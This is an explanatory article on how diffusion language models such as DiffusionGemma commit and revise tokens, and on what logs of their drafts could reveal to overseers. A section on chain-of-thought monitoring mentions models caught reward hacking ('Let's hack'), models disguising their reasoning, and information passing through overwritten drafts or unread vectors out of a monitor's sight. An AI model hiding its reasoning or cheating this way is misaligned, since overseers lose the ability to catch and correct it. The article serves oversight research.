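# Commitment order and token revision as a record of how diffusion language models decide

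## How does a diffusion language model write text, and what can be recorded?

A diffusion language model writes a stretch of text by starting from noise and refining the whole stretch over several passes. Most chatbots instead produce one word or piece of a word at a time, from left to right. Because a diffusion model produces a series of rough drafts before its final text, anyone who runs one can save the drafts and log which words settled early and which changed. Researchers have begun to ask whether such a log could help people oversee these models, much as they already read the written reasoning of ordinary ones.

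### Writing from left to right

Language models handle text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words from a fixed vocabulary. An autoregressive model, the ordinary kind, computes a probability for every possible next token given all the tokens so far, picks one, appends it and starts again. For a text $x$ of $L$ tokens this amounts to

$$p(x) = \prod_{i=1}^{L} p(x^i \mid x^{<i}),$$

where $x^{<i}$ stands for everything before position $i$. A written token never changes, and the order of writing carries no information, because it is always the same order.

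The method is slow for a single user because the hardware spends most of its time loading the model's weights from memory and must reload them for every token, according to Google's *Diffusion in Text Generation Explained*. Speed is the main commercial reason for trying alternatives. The *DiffusionGemma Technical Report* (2026) states that DiffusionGemma, the open model Google DeepMind released in June 2026, produces around 20 tokens per pass on average.

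### Adding noise and learning to remove it

Diffusion came to language from image generation. The method gradually corrupts data and trains a network to reverse the corruption. Dieleman (2026), in *Continuous diffusion language models*, dates the first language versions to 2021. These corrupted the tokens themselves, an approach called discrete diffusion. In 2022, many papers instead turned tokens into continuous vectors and added noise to the vectors. After 2023, nearly all new research returned to discrete diffusion, although Dieleman sees the continuous approach making a comeback in 2026.

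The corruption half of the recipe, the forward process, needs no learning. Take a clean stretch of text $x_0$ and a noise level $t$ between 0 and 1. In DiffusionGemma each position follows the rule

$$P(x_t^i \mid x_0^i) = \kappa_t\,\delta(x_t^i, x_0^i) + (1-\kappa_t)\,\frac{1}{V}.$$

Here $V$ is the size of the vocabulary, $\delta$ equals 1 when the two tokens match and 0 otherwise, and $\kappa_t$ falls from 1 at $t=0$ to 0 at $t=1$. Each position keeps its token with probability $\kappa_t$ and otherwise gets a token drawn at random from the whole vocabulary. For training, Google DeepMind's team picked a noise level at random, corrupted the text to that level, and trained the network to predict the original token at every position. The loss is the usual one for language models, the negative log of the probability the network assigned to the correct tokens.

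Generation runs the process backwards, starting from pure noise. At every step, the network estimates the finished text from the current noisy version, rather than predicting the next, slightly cleaner draft. So the first pass already produces a full guess at the answer, however poor, which can be logged.

The fixed-length stretch that the model refines together is the canvas, and in DiffusionGemma it holds 256 tokens. One pass over it, together with the choice of what to keep, is a denoising step. Two separate things happen within a step:

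- The network reads the canvas and the prompt and returns, for each of the 256 positions, a probability for each of roughly 262,000 tokens.
- The sampler, a short procedure outside the network, turns those probabilities into the next canvas. DiffusionGemma's sampler draws a candidate token at every position, keeps the candidates at positions where the network is confident, and overwrites the rest with fresh random tokens.

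A commitment is the sampler's decision to keep a token, which it may later reverse. Confidence here means low entropy, where entropy measures how widely the network spreads its probability over different tokens. Google DeepMind's team recommends one rule for keeping tokens but notes that the model also works with others, so the same network can produce quite different records depending on how it is run.

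DiffusionGemma's sampler allows up to 48 steps per canvas but stops once the predictions are confident and have stopped changing, which takes about 12 steps on average. It then returns the network's top prediction at every position. The final text can therefore include tokens the sampler never accepted, so a log of acceptances alone will not always reproduce the output. For text longer than 256 tokens, the model freezes the finished canvas and starts a new one to its right, which is called block-wise decoding.

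### Masks or random tokens

Diffusion language models use two main kinds of noise. In masked diffusion, the forward process replaces tokens with a special mask symbol, and generation starts from a canvas full of masks and fills them in. In the plain form of this method, a filled position stays filled, which Google gives as its reason for choosing uniform-state diffusion instead. Uniform-state diffusion uses random tokens as noise, as in the formula above. No symbol marks a position as empty, every position can change until the canvas is finished, and the sampler can return a doubtful token to noise, which is called renoising.

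In a log of masked diffusion, a reader can see which positions are still unfilled at each step. In uniform-state diffusion, every position always holds an ordinary token, so the reader also needs the sampler's list of accepted positions to tell intended tokens from noise.

DiffusionGemma is a uniform-state model, as its technical report explicitly states. *Neither Parallel Nor Sequential* (Asaria, Salomone and Gandhi, 2026), the most detailed study of the order in which DiffusionGemma commits tokens, mistakenly calls it a masked model throughout. The error has little effect on the paper's measurements, which come from the sampler's own acceptance decisions. But where the paper says that a position "returns to masked", the position went back to a random token.

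### Tokens accepted in the same step

In each step, the network makes all its predictions from the same input canvas, and the sampler then draws a token at each position separately. A draw at one position therefore cannot influence a draw at another until the next pass, when both are part of the input canvas.

Drawing tokens separately at several positions in one pass can produce combinations that don't belong together. Suppose a prompt asks for an American city, two positions remain open, and the network gives equal weight to "New York" and "Los Angeles". "New" and "Los" each have probability one half at the left position, as do "York" and "Angeles" at the right. Separate draws produce each of the four combinations a quarter of the time, so half of all draws give "New Angeles" or "Los York". If the sampler keeps only "Los" and leaves the other position as noise, the next pass is conditioned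 on "Los", and "Angeles" becomes nearly certain.

DiffusionGemma's sampler guards against this by capping the total uncertainty it accepts in one step. The cap is 0.1 nats (the natural-log unit of entropy), and a fifty-fifty choice has about 0.69 nats, so the sampler would accept at most one of the two positions.

Tokens committed in the same step thus have no order between them. Their values are drawn independently, and a drawn value can affect other tokens only from the next step onward. The tokens can still be related, because the network computes all its predictions jointly and can favour matching words at neighbouring positions.

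### An invented trace

The following invented trace has a canvas of eight positions and runs for four steps. The prompt is "Is 51 prime? Answer first, then give the reason." The imaginary model is a uniform-state model, and its sampler accepts any prediction with probability of at least 0.85. Accepted tokens are in bold, and everything else is noise.

| | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
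| Start | river | under | soft | Monday | of | glass | seven | ran |
| After step 1 | cup | north | it | blue | door | sang | when | **.** |
| After step 2 | **Yes** | **,** | **51** | **equals** | lamp | to | green | **.** |
| After step 3 | **Yes** | **,** | **51** | **equals** | **3** | **times** | **17** | **.** |
| After step 4 | **No** | **,** | **51** | **equals** | **3** | **times** | **17** | **.** |

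The full stop at position 8 is an early commitment because the sampler accepted it in step 1 and never changed it. Position 1 has a revision, which is a change to a token the sampler had already committed. The sampler first accepted a token there in step 2, but the position's commitment time, the step after which it no longer changes, is step 4. A log of only first acceptances would list position 1 among the early commitments and omit the revision.

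"Yes" remained after step 3 because the network predicted position 1 in that step from the canvas left by step 2, which still had noise where the factors now are. The network first had "3 times 17" as input in step 4, and the answer flipped.

In the trace, the factors settled before the answer did, although the final sentence reads as if the model answered first and then justified its answer. This order fits the idea that the factors caused the correction but doesn't prove it, because the network might have dropped "Yes" on another pass anyway. To find out, an experimenter would have to rerun step 4 with different tokens in positions 5 to 7 and check whether "No" still appeared.

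### What there is to record

A log of a real model can go to several depths. From the most to the least visible, the layers are:

1. The final text. Every user receives this. In the invented trace it is the sentence with "No" in it, and "Yes" has left no mark.
2. The canvas at each step. Here "Yes" turns up. For DiffusionGemma, 12 steps of 256 tokens come to about 3,000 tokens for each finished canvas, or twelve times the length of the text itself.
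3. The accepted positions. This layer separates commitments from noise. Asaria and his co-authors obtained it by attaching a hook to the function in which DiffusionGemma's sampler makes its choices, which left the weights and the choices untouched.
4. The confidences. One entropy value per position makes 256 numbers per step. The complete set of probabilities runs to some 67 million numbers per step, so a practical log will keep a summary, such as the entropy or the few likeliest tokens. In the invented case, a drop in the probability of "Yes" from 0.95 in step 2 to 0.88 in step 3 would show up only here.
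5. The self-conditioning vectors, which carry the previous step's predictions into the next step.
6. The hidden activations, meaning the numbers that the network computes internally on each pass.

The canvas does not include the fifth layer. At each position, DiffusionGemma averages the vectors that represent the tokens of its vocabulary, weighting each by its token's current probability, and passes the result to the next step. If "Yes" and "No" are both probable at a position, the canvas can hold only one of them (or a random token), while the averaged vector blends both. Information can therefore travel from step to step without ever appearing as a token in the drafts.

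A fixed formula converts the probabilities (layer four) into the vectors (layer five), so a complete log of the probabilities would determine the vectors, and a partial log might come close. Engels, McDougall and colleagues (2026) tested this in *How Transparent is DiffusionGemma?* by building the vectors from only those tokens with a probability above 0.03. Performance on their mathematics, science and coding benchmarks stayed about the same. The later forum study *does diffusiongemma do latent reasoning* kept only the single most likely token and found similar results with a gentler sampler and more steps, but it also found rare cases in which a runner-up token affected the result.

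A behavioural record would not normally include the model's hidden activations, which researchers study with different tools. *DLM-Scope*, for example, applies sparse autoencoders, which break a network's activations into features that people can try to interpret, and finds that these features give useful signals about decoding order.

The visible trajectory means the first three layers, or the first four if the log includes confidences. A person or another language model can read these layers without inspecting the network's internals. However, Engels and colleagues point out that extracting predictions at every step would make an automated monitor's input much longer and costlier.

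### Why overseers want it

Interest in these records comes from chain-of-thought monitoring. Many current models write out their reasoning, the chain of thought, before they answer. An automated monitor reads this reasoning and flags anything suspicious, so that someone can block the action or investigate. Korbak, Balesni and colleagues (2025), in *Chain of Thought Monitorability*, argue that monitoring works as well as it does for two reasons. First, models tend to write out their reasoning even when they don't need to, and models caught cheating have often written something as blunt as "Let's hack" beforehand. Second, on hard enough tasks, a standard autoregressive model has to write out a long series of dependent reasoning steps, because only written tokens carry results from the last layers of the network back to the first. Korbak and colleagues add that the written reasoning is incomplete,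 that a model could learn to disguise it, and that new architectures might remove the need for it.

Diffusion models are one such architecture. They can still write a chain of thought, as DiffusionGemma does. But within a canvas, the network may run a dozen times or more, each pass building on the last, and the intermediate results are held in drafts that the sampler overwrites and vectors that nobody reads. The argument from necessity therefore no longer applies to the final text alone, since steps the model needs may appear only in those drafts or vectors. Engels and colleagues describe a number puzzle in which DiffusionGemma used a digit to work out later terms, then replaced it before finishing the answer. They also found DiffusionGemma's final text about as useful to monitors as that of Gemma 4, the autoregressive model it derives from. However, their test answers spanned many canvases,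 which the model writes in order from left to right, as an autoregressive model writes tokens.

Keeping the record could help recover information that the final text may have lost. It could also show which words the model withdrew, which an autoregressive model doesn't record.

### Which models can be logged

Logging the trajectory requires control of the sampler, so an outsider needs a model whose weights can be downloaded and run. DiffusionGemma is the most convenient as of late 2026. It has a permissive licence and 25.2 billion parameters, of which about 3.8 billion are active for any one token. Google also worked with the developers of vLLM, a widely used program for serving models, so that people can run the model on their own machines. A compressed version fits in 18 gigabytes of graphics memory.

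The LLaDA and Dream families, which supply most of the other evidence, also have public weights. Both began with masked diffusion. The Decoder's *ByteDance's "iLLaDA" is a diffusion language model that keeps up with Qwen2.5* compares three models of similar size: LLaDA 8B; Dream 7B, adapted from the autoregressive model Qwen2.5; and iLLaDA, an 8-billion-parameter successor to LLaDA that Renmin University and ByteDance trained from scratch on 12 trillion tokens and released in 2026. The difference in origin could affect the record, since a model adapted from an autoregressive one may keep some of its tendency to generate text from left to right.

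Ant Group's LLaDA 2.x models are much larger. Yicai's *蚂蚁正式发布LLaDA2.2* (2026) reports that the newest, LLaDA2.2, came out on 27 July 2026. According to OhmyNews' *앤트그룹, 왜 확산 모델로 AI 에이전트에 도전하는가*, it has 100 billion parameters and can insert and delete tokens as well as substitute them. Insertions and deletions shift every token to their right, so a log can use position numbers to track tokens only if it also stores these edits.

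The Mercury models, from the company Inception, are closed, so Google DeepMind's team had to measure the speed of Mercury 2 through a public interface. Inception has since released Mercury 2.5 and, in October 2026, Mercury 3. Inception's *Diffusion at Scale* calls Mercury 3 the most capable diffusion language model so far and reports benchmark results on a par with or better than those of GPT-6 Luna and Claude Haiku 5.5, the fast models of OpenAI and Anthropic. Mercury 3 is also available through programming interfaces, so outsiders can time it and grade its answers, but only Inception can attach a hook to its sampler.

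## How does the sampler choose which tokens to commit first, and what does the order reveal?

Commitment order records the sampler's choices, so what it reveals depends on the rule the sampler uses to choose. These rules range from random selection to a small neural network trained to make the choice. Most come from research on masked diffusion, where committing a token is called unmasking.

### Random order

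In the plainest form of masked diffusion, chance decides. A schedule $\alpha_t$, the counterpart of $\kappa_t$ in DiffusionGemma's formula, sets the share of tokens still intact at noise level $t$. When the sampler moves from level $t$ to a lower level $s$, it fills each remaining mask with probability

$$\frac{\alpha_s-\alpha_t}{1-\alpha_t}.$$

With the schedule $\alpha_t = 1-t$, a step from $t = 0.5$ to $t = 0.4$ fills each remaining mask with probability 0.1/0.5, or one in five. This probability doesn't depend on the position or the token predicted there, so the order is completely random, as *Unifying Masked Diffusion Models with Various Generation Orders and Beyond* (2026) points out.

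If the sampler chooses positions at random, the order in which it commits tokens holds no information about the model, because another random seed would give a different order even for the same finished text. The model's logged predictions might still be worth reading.

Random order also lowers accuracy. In *KLASS*, Kim, Hong and colleagues (2025) ran LLaDA 8B and Dream 7B on GSM8K, a set of grade-school maths problems, committing one token per step for 256 steps. LLaDA solved 67.1% of the problems in random order and 75.1% when the sampler always chose the most confident position. Dream solved 37.4% and 79.6%, respectively. LLaDA generated text in blocks of 64 tokens, so its order was random only within each block, which may partly explain why random order lowered its accuracy less.

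### Ranking positions by confidence

The usual alternatives score every open position from the network's prediction there. Let $p_i(v)$ be the probability of token $v$ at position $i$, and let $y_1$ and $y_2$ be the two likeliest tokens. Ben-Hamu, Gat and colleagues (2025), in *Accelerated Sampling from Masked Diffusion Models via Entropy Bounded Unmasking*, list the common scores:

- Confidence, $p_i(y_1)$, highest first.
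- Margin, $p_i(y_1)-p_i(y_2)$, largest first.
- Entropy, $H_i=-\sum_v p_i(v)\ln p_i(v)$, lowest first.

Confidence, entropy and margin can rank positions differently. Suppose the network gives three tokens at position A probabilities of 0.50, 0.45 and 0.05. At position B, it gives one token 0.45 and eleven others 0.05 each. Confidence puts A first (0.50 against 0.45), and so does entropy (0.86 nats against 2.01). Margin puts B first (0.40 against 0.05), because A's top two tokens are nearly tied. In *Learning Generation Orders for Masked Discrete Diffusion Models via Variational Inference*, Fox, Liu and colleagues (2026) explain the margin rule as a way to hold a position back until it has a single clear favourite. The log can therefore show opposite commitment orders for the same predictions, depending on which rule the sampler uses.

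The simplest way to use a score is to commit the best $k$ positions at each step. With $k=1$, the log records a complete ordering of the tokens. With a larger $k$, the sampler has to commit $k$ tokens even when the network has low confidence at every position, so an early commitment shows only that the position scored better than those not chosen at that step. This fixed quota can also reduce accuracy. In experiments by Kim and colleagues, Dream's score on the programming test HumanEval fell from 58.5% to 42.9% with $k=2$.

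With a fixed threshold, the sampler has no quota and commits every position whose top probability exceeds, say, 0.9. An early commitment then means that the probability the model gave the token exceeded the threshold, regardless of the probabilities at other positions. On GSM8K, this cut LLaDA's average from 256 steps to 74 with no loss of accuracy, but Dream's accuracy dropped to 73.7%. LLaDA's shorter runs also leave a coarser log, with roughly 74 batches of commitments instead of 256 single ones.

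KLASS adds a test of stability. A prediction can be confident and still be on the move, so the sampler also measures how far each position's probabilities have shifted since the previous step, using the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence:

$$d_i=\sum_v p_i^{\text{now}}(v)\,\ln\frac{p_i^{\text{now}}(v)}{p_i^{\text{before}}(v)}.$$

The value $d_i$ is zero when the network's prediction for position $i$ has not changed. The sampler commits a position if $d_i$ stayed below a small threshold in each of the last two comparisons and the top probability is high enough. If no position qualifies, it commits the most confident ones. KLASS brought Dream's accuracy on GSM8K back up to 79.4%, in 156 steps. A reader can learn a little more from a commitment under KLASS than from one under a plain threshold because, except when the sampler uses the fallback, the network must have made nearly the same prediction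 several times in a row.

Kim and colleagues also prove that a wrong token cannot stay perfectly stable if the network would correct it once the surrounding text is in place, because its probabilities have to change before then. The guarantee is weak over long runs because the minimum average shift it guarantees shrinks with the square of the number of steps. Over 256 steps, that minimum is at most about 0.00003, far below the lowest threshold in their experiments (0.001), so a wrong token whose probabilities drift slowly enough would still pass the stability test.

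### The entropy-bounded rule

DiffusionGemma's cap on the uncertainty accepted in one step comes from Ben-Hamu and colleagues. The full rule works as follows:

1. Sort the open positions by a score. Ben-Hamu and colleagues allow any of the three above, while DiffusionGemma uses entropy, lowest first.
2. Going down the list, find the largest set $U$ for which the summed entropy, minus the largest single entropy in the set, stays within a bound $\gamma$:

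$$\sum_{i\in U}H_i-\max_{i\in U}H_i\le\gamma.$$

3. Draw a token separately at each position in $U$ and keep it.

Take five positions with entropies of 0.001, 0.02, 0.05, 0.08 and 0.6 nats.

| Positions in the set | Summed entropy | Largest entropy | Sum minus largest |
|---|---|---|---|
| First 1 | 0.001 | 0.001 | 0 |
| First 2 | 0.021 | 0.02 | 0.001 |
| First 3 | 0.071 | 0.05 | 0.021 |
| First 4 | 0.151 | 0.08 | 0.071 |
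| All 5 | 0.751 | 0.6 | 0.151 |

At $\gamma=0.1$ the sampler accepts four positions, because 0.071 is within the bound and 0.151 is not. At $\gamma=0.2$ it accepts all five. An entropy of 0.6 nats corresponds to a choice between two tokens at roughly 71% and 29%, so the looser setting commits an uncertain token in the same step as four nearly certain ones. Because a log of acceptances would list all five at the same step, you couldn't tell from their order which one was uncertain.

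The rule leaves out the largest entropy, which belongs to the riskiest token, because it is meant to limit only the kind of error that produces "New Angeles". The dependence that separate draws ignore equals the sum of the positions' entropies minus their joint entropy, which is the uncertainty about all of them together. The joint entropy is never smaller than the largest single entropy, so subtracting the largest entropy from the sum gives an upper limit on the ignored dependence. A lone position has nothing to clash with, so the sampler can always accept one, however uncertain it is. The limit is approximate in practice because the sampler has to use the network's entropies in place of the true ones.

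At $\gamma=0$ the rule normally commits one token per step, and at $\gamma=\infty$ it commits everything at once. Ben-Hamu and colleagues tried settings in between with Dream on MBPP, a set of short Python exercises, using a canvas of 512 tokens. Committing one token at a time took 512 steps and solved 58.8% of the exercises. With $\gamma=0.001$ the model took 175 steps on average and solved 59.2%, and with $\gamma=0.1$ it took 85 and solved 58%. The scores are close, but the last setting leaves only a sixth as many intermediate states to examine.

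### DiffusionGemma's settings

Besides the 0.1-nat cap and the 48-step limit, the *DiffusionGemma Technical Report* recommends a temperature that starts at 0.8 and falls linearly towards 0.4. The sampler divides the network's raw scores by the temperature before converting them to probabilities, so values below 1 make the highest-scoring token more probable. Because the sampler computes entropies after this division, the schedule affects which positions it accepts.

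Suppose the network's unadjusted prediction at some position stays at 90% for one token and 10% for another. In step 1, at temperature 0.8, the entropy is 0.23 nats. By step 12, around where an average run ends, the temperature has dropped to about 0.71 and the entropy to 0.18. By step 48, the entropy would be 0.03. The position becomes easier to accept even though the network's prediction hasn't changed. The temperature at a given step also depends on the cap on steps. If the cap were 12 instead of 48, the temperature in step 12 would be about 0.43, and the same prediction would have an entropy of 0.04. Anyone comparing two logs therefore needs the step number and the cap along with the tokens. *One Block Ahead* (Shen, Ku and colleagues, 2026) likewise treats the denoising time as information that the tokens alone can't provide.

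At each step the sampler sorts all 256 positions afresh and draws new tokens, even where it had already accepted one.

The sampler accepts tokens in large batches. On most tasks with longer answers, Asaria and colleagues counted between 13 and 26 tokens of actual content per acceptance call, and all the tokens in a call are tied in the order. Asaria and colleagues also note that accepted tokens have entropy far below the 0.1 bound, and they describe the commitment as aggressive. Comparing individual tokens with the bound is a bit misleading, because the whole batch shares it. If the sampler accepts 25 tokens at once, all but the least certain must average about 0.004 nats or less.

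The stopping rule counts the predictions as confident when their mean entropy over the canvas is at most 0.005 nats, and as settled when every position's top prediction is the same as in the previous step. A mean of 0.005 over 256 positions allows 1.28 nats in total, so one position could still be split evenly between two tokens (0.69 nats) when the run ends, as long as its top prediction did not change. The mean includes the padding after a short answer, which usually has almost no entropy, so the run can stop with more uncertainty per word in a short answer than in a long one.

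The number of steps roughly indicates how hard the task was for the network. DiffusionGemma tends to use fewer steps for code than for ordinary prose, and more for hard programming problems than for easy ones. But a run can also finish quickly because it failed. An earlier training checkpoint often repeated the same tokens when Google DeepMind's team ran it with the 48-step limit. Each repetition was easy to predict, so entropy collapsed and the stopping rule ended the run early.

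### What an early commitment means

Under any of these fixed rules, the network's probabilities and the settings determine which positions are accepted. Someone who has logged the entropies can work out which positions DiffusionGemma's sampler accepted, but the accepted positions aren't enough to recover the entropies. Commitment order is therefore a coarse summary of confidence and adds no information to a log that already includes the confidences.

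The commitment order also shows where the model was confident, but not why. When a model writes a letter about a loan application, the sampler will probably commit "Dear" and "Kind regards" before the decision, because nearly every such letter has them. If it also commits "declined" in the first step, the network may have relied on the applicant's income, a general tendency to decline, or the applicant's name, and the order would be the same in each case.

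There is good evidence that the sampler often commits formulaic tokens early. In *Empirical Analysis of Decoding Biases in Masked Diffusion Models*, Huang, Liu and colleagues (2025) tracked what they call trivial tokens, such as spaces, line breaks, full stops and "the". These made up nearly 40% of the tokens picked under a confidence rule, compared with about 20% of the tokens an autoregressive model writes. The researchers' explanation is that punctuation and common words are easier to predict than content, so a rule that selects for low uncertainty picks them first. The sampler also favoured the two ends of the text.

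This gets worse far from any known text. *Why Mask Diffusion Does Not Work* (2025) argues that the network then has to average over everything that might come before a position, which favors frequent tokens that fit almost anywhere. In a test with LLaDA, the predictions for most of an empty canvas were commas, followed by a long run of end-of-text markers. Longer passages can also be easy to predict. On the Python exercises, Ben-Hamu and colleagues noticed that the model would repeat the task instructions after the end of its solution, text with no bearing on the answer, while parts of the solution were still blank.

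Early padding can still show roughly how long a reply will be. Engels and colleagues asked DiffusionGemma to explain photosynthesis in two sentences. After one step, when most of the words were undecided, it gave padding a probability near 100% everywhere beyond position 55, and the reply ended up 50 tokens long. But a reader who wants to know how the model reached a conclusion would have to filter out padding first, as Asaria and colleagues do in their measurements.

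The model's confidence in a token is also a poor guide to how much committing it affects other positions. *Information-Guided Frontier Decoding* (2026) compares the entropy of neighbouring positions before and after a commitment. In its example, committing "Starbucks" made the surrounding tokens much easier to predict and "2024" helped somewhat, while punctuation made almost no difference. But committing punctuation early may still do harm. When Huang and colleagues made the sampler reject trivial picks with some probability and choose a content word instead, accuracy on GSM8K rose steadily with the rejection rate. They suspect that an early full stop or line break fixes the layout of the reasoning before the model has determined what it needs to contain.

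Not every study finds that formulaic tokens commit first. *Measuring Temporal Linguistic Emergence in Diffusion Language Models* (2026) used LLaDA on Wikipedia text and found that numbers committed earliest, after 3.4 steps on average, followed by nouns and verbs. Function words and punctuation came last, at 4.9 and 5.0 steps. The study covers a single setting and defines commitment as the point where a token stabilises, which may differ from when it is first accepted. Early tokens still tend to be formulaic, but this is worth checking for each model and task.

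Operators can also change the order without changing the model's weights. Huang and colleagues multiply each position's confidence by two factors. One shrinks with distance from the start of the text, and the other is smaller for tokens that are common in a large reference corpus. This improved results by more than 7% on average over other decoding methods. The log would also have fewer early commas and a stronger drift from left to right.

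### When order should make no difference

If the network's predictions matched the true frequencies exactly and the sampler drew one token at a time from those predictions, every order would give the same distribution of texts.

This is easy to check with a toy dataset from *Why Mask Diffusion Does Not Work*. The first position holds A or A′, the second holds B or B′, and the middle column shows how often each pair occurs.

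| Pair | Frequency in the data | Frequency if drawn in the same step |
|---|---|---|
| A B | 34% | 38% |
| A B′ | 21% | 17% |
| A′ B | 35% | 31% |
| A′ B′ | 10% | 14% |

If the sampler starts with the first position, it draws A 55% of the time and then B in 34 of those 55 cases, so it produces AB 34% of the time. If it starts with the second position, it draws B 69% of the time and then A in 34 of those 69 cases, which is again 34%. Both orders give the same probability because of the chain rule, which applies to texts of any length. *Any-Order Flexible Length Masked Diffusion* (2025) calls this result a "folklore fact" and extends the proof to samplers that choose each position based on the text so far, as the confidence rules do.

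In this ideal case, all orders lead to the same distribution of answers, so an unusual order would not be evidence of an unusual answer. Real systems differ from the ideal in several ways.

One is parallel sampling, which produces "New Angeles". In the right-hand column, a perfect model draws both tokens in the same step, and AB replaces A′B as the most common pair. Zhang, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *Generation Order and Parallel Decoding in Masked Diffusion Models*, stress that improving the model's individual predictions cannot remove this error. How the sampler groups positions into steps therefore affects what the model writes.

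Many experiments also take the most likely token every time instead of sampling, as Kim and colleagues did with LLaDA. The guarantee then fails even for a perfect model that commits one token at a time. In the toy dataset, starting on the left produces AB, but starting on the right commits B first and then A′, because A′B is slightly more common than AB.

The last departure is that no trained network is perfect. Zhang and colleagues write the total error of a model that generates in order $\pi$ as

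$$\mathrm{KL}\big(p_\theta^{\pi}\,\|\,p_{\text{data}}\big)=\sum_{t=1}^{T}\mathbb{E}_{x_{\pi(<t)}\sim p_\theta^{\pi}}\big[\epsilon_\theta(x_{\pi(<t)})\big].$$

Here $\epsilon_\theta$ is the error of the next prediction given the text committed so far, and the average is over texts that the model has written in that order. An early mistake becomes part of the input to every later prediction, so starting with unreliable predictions can make the later ones worse. If uncertain predictions tend to be less accurate, which the paper's measurements support, it makes sense to commit the easy tokens first and leave the hard ones until more context is available.

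That argument is about limiting damage, and it holds whether or not the easy tokens contribute to the model's reasoning. Committing easy tokens first also doesn't always give better results. Fox and colleagues trained a small model of 170 million parameters on GSM8K. With four steps, random order solved 29.0% of the problems and the top-probability rule solved 23.7%. With twelve steps, the top-probability rule solved 41.1% and random order solved 37.0%.

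### When a second network picks the order

Some researchers replace the fixed rule with a policy, a small network that learns which positions to commit. Sakurai, Xu and Yoon (2026), in *What Makes a Good Unmasking Policy?*, built one with 856,000 parameters, about 0.01% of the size of the LLaDA model it steers. They ran LLaDA with a 0.9 confidence threshold on maths problems and saved every canvas from the runs that ended in a correct answer. They labelled each open position on each canvas as ready to commit or not, and trained the policy to predict the labels while keeping LLaDA's weights fixed.

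The meaning of the commitment order depends on which positions the labels mark as ready. Earlier policies counted a position as ready if its current prediction matched the final text. Sakurai and colleagues found that 28.7% of those labels were too permissive, because committing the token early would take LLaDA to a canvas that the saved run never visited. Their own labels mark only positions that the policy can fill in one jump and still reach a later canvas of the same run. Their policy's order is therefore a compressed version of the threshold rule's order.

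The policy receives the top probability at each position and LLaDA's hidden activations as input. Adding the activations cut the number of passes on GSM8K from 52.9 to 42.1 at the same target accuracy, so they influence when tokens commit. Since the order no longer depends on confidence alone, a reader with a full log of canvases and probabilities could not work out why the sampler accepted one position and left another without also seeing the activations.

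*Learning Unmasking Policies for Diffusion Language Models* (2025) uses reinforcement learning, which rewards good outcomes, to train a separate policy for each balance of speed and accuracy. Fox and colleagues train their policy to imitate a helper network that is given the finished text and computes a convenient order for it. Their policy scored 33.1% on GSM8K with about four steps, higher than both fixed rules. *Adaptive Order Policies for Masked Diffusion* (2026) describes a policy that developers can either add to an already trained model or train together with the model.

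Whether the main network was trained together with the policy affects how the log can be interpreted. If the main network stayed fixed, an investigator can take a saved canvas, work out which positions a plain confidence rule would have accepted, and attribute any difference to the policy. If the two networks trained together, the policy also influenced the confidences, so the same comparison can't separate the policy's effect from the confidences.

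## When can a committed token change, and what does a revision show?

Whether a committed token can change depends on the sampler and, in some models, on extra training. In plain masked diffusion, a committed token never changes. Later designs reopen positions at random, reopen those that look doubtful, or overwrite tokens directly, and DiffusionGemma's sampler reselects which tokens to keep at every step. A revised token can therefore mean different things in logs from different systems.

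### Permanent commitments

In plain masked diffusion, the training noise makes commitments permanent. The forward process only replaces tokens with masks, so any position without a mask must still hold its original token, and the reverse process has nothing to correct there. *Remasking Discrete Diffusion Models with Inference-Time Scaling* (Wang, Schiff and colleagues, 2025) calls this the "failure to remask" property.

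If committed tokens cannot change, each token's first acceptance is also its final one, so the log of a run has one entry per position, giving the step, the token and its probability at that step. The log shows which tokens had a low probability when they were committed, but not whether the model would still choose them given the rest of the finished text.

### Reopening positions by lot

ReMDM, the sampler that Wang and colleagues propose, lets tokens change without retraining the network. At each step, it returns every filled position to the mask with probability $\sigma_t$. To stay on schedule, it has to fill the existing masks faster than before, each with probability

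$$\frac{\alpha_s-(1-\sigma_t)\,\alpha_t}{1-\alpha_t}.$$

Setting $\sigma_t=0$ gives the plain rule. In the earlier example, the sampler steps from $t=0.5$ to $t=0.4$ on a canvas of 100 positions, half of them filled. Without remasking, it fills 10 of the 50 masks on average, bringing the total filled to 60. With $\sigma_t=0.1$, it remasks an average of 5 filled positions and fills 15 of the 50 masks (30%), so the total is again 60.

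Operators can cap $\sigma_t$, scale it down, or turn on remasking only late in the run. In one version, the sampler first fills most positions, then remasks and refills some of them for a while, keeping the filled share constant, and finally fills the remaining masks.

If every filled position has the same chance of reopening, the choice of positions carries no information about the model, just as with random commitment order. The token the network puts back can still be informative, because it is a second prediction made with more context. A useful log would list each reopening, the value of $\sigma_t$, and the tokens before and after.

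Another version makes doubtful tokens more likely to be reopened by weighting each filled position by $e^{-\psi}$, where $\psi$ is the probability the token had when the sampler last committed it. Since $\psi$ lies between 0 and 1, the most doubtful token is at most $e$ (about 2.7) times as likely to be reopened as the most certain one, so the choice is still largely random. The score can also be out of date. Kim, Kim and colleagues (2025), in *Fine-Tuning Masked Diffusion for Provable Self-Correction*, illustrate this with Sudoku, where a digit that fitted an earlier board may clash with the current one.

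### Reopening doubtful tokens

In *Re-evaluating Confidence Remasking in Masked Diffusion Language Models*, Frković, Jazbec and colleagues (2026) tested three methods that use up-to-date confidence and need no retraining. Saber reopens the tokens whose confidence has dropped the most since the previous step. COVER can keep, remask or replace a token. They studied the third method, WINO, most closely.

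WINO estimates how probable a token would be if the network predicted it without that token as input. For each position in the current block, it adds a spare mask at the same place in the text, with no access to the token there. If the token's predicted probability at the spare mask is below a threshold (0.8 in most of the tests), the sampler reopens the position. It also limits the number of reopenings per step so that a run can't loop endlessly.

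This hidden-token probability belongs in its own field in the log. When the researchers had WINO use the network's ordinary confidence at filled positions instead, remasking brought no benefit. One likely reason is that masked models train only on masked positions, so their output at a filled position may not be a reliable check on the token already there.

When WINO reopened a token, the network put the same one back in roughly 75% to 90% of cases with LLaDA and 80% to 95% with Dream. Researchers call this a flip-flop. Reopening the neighbouring tokens as well didn't lower the rate, and drawing the new token at random lowered it only slightly. Flip-flops were about equally common in right and wrong answers (76.3% and 77.6% on MATH-500, a set of competition problems).

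WINO did pick out uncertain positions, though. In a test with random sampling on MATH-500, it reopened 3.6% of positions. Their average entropy was 1.15 nats when the sampler first committed them, compared with 0.63 over all positions, and had fallen to 0.43 when it committed them for the last time. The reopenings are therefore a reasonable guide to where the network had been unsure, but counting each one as a change of text would greatly overstate how much the text changed.

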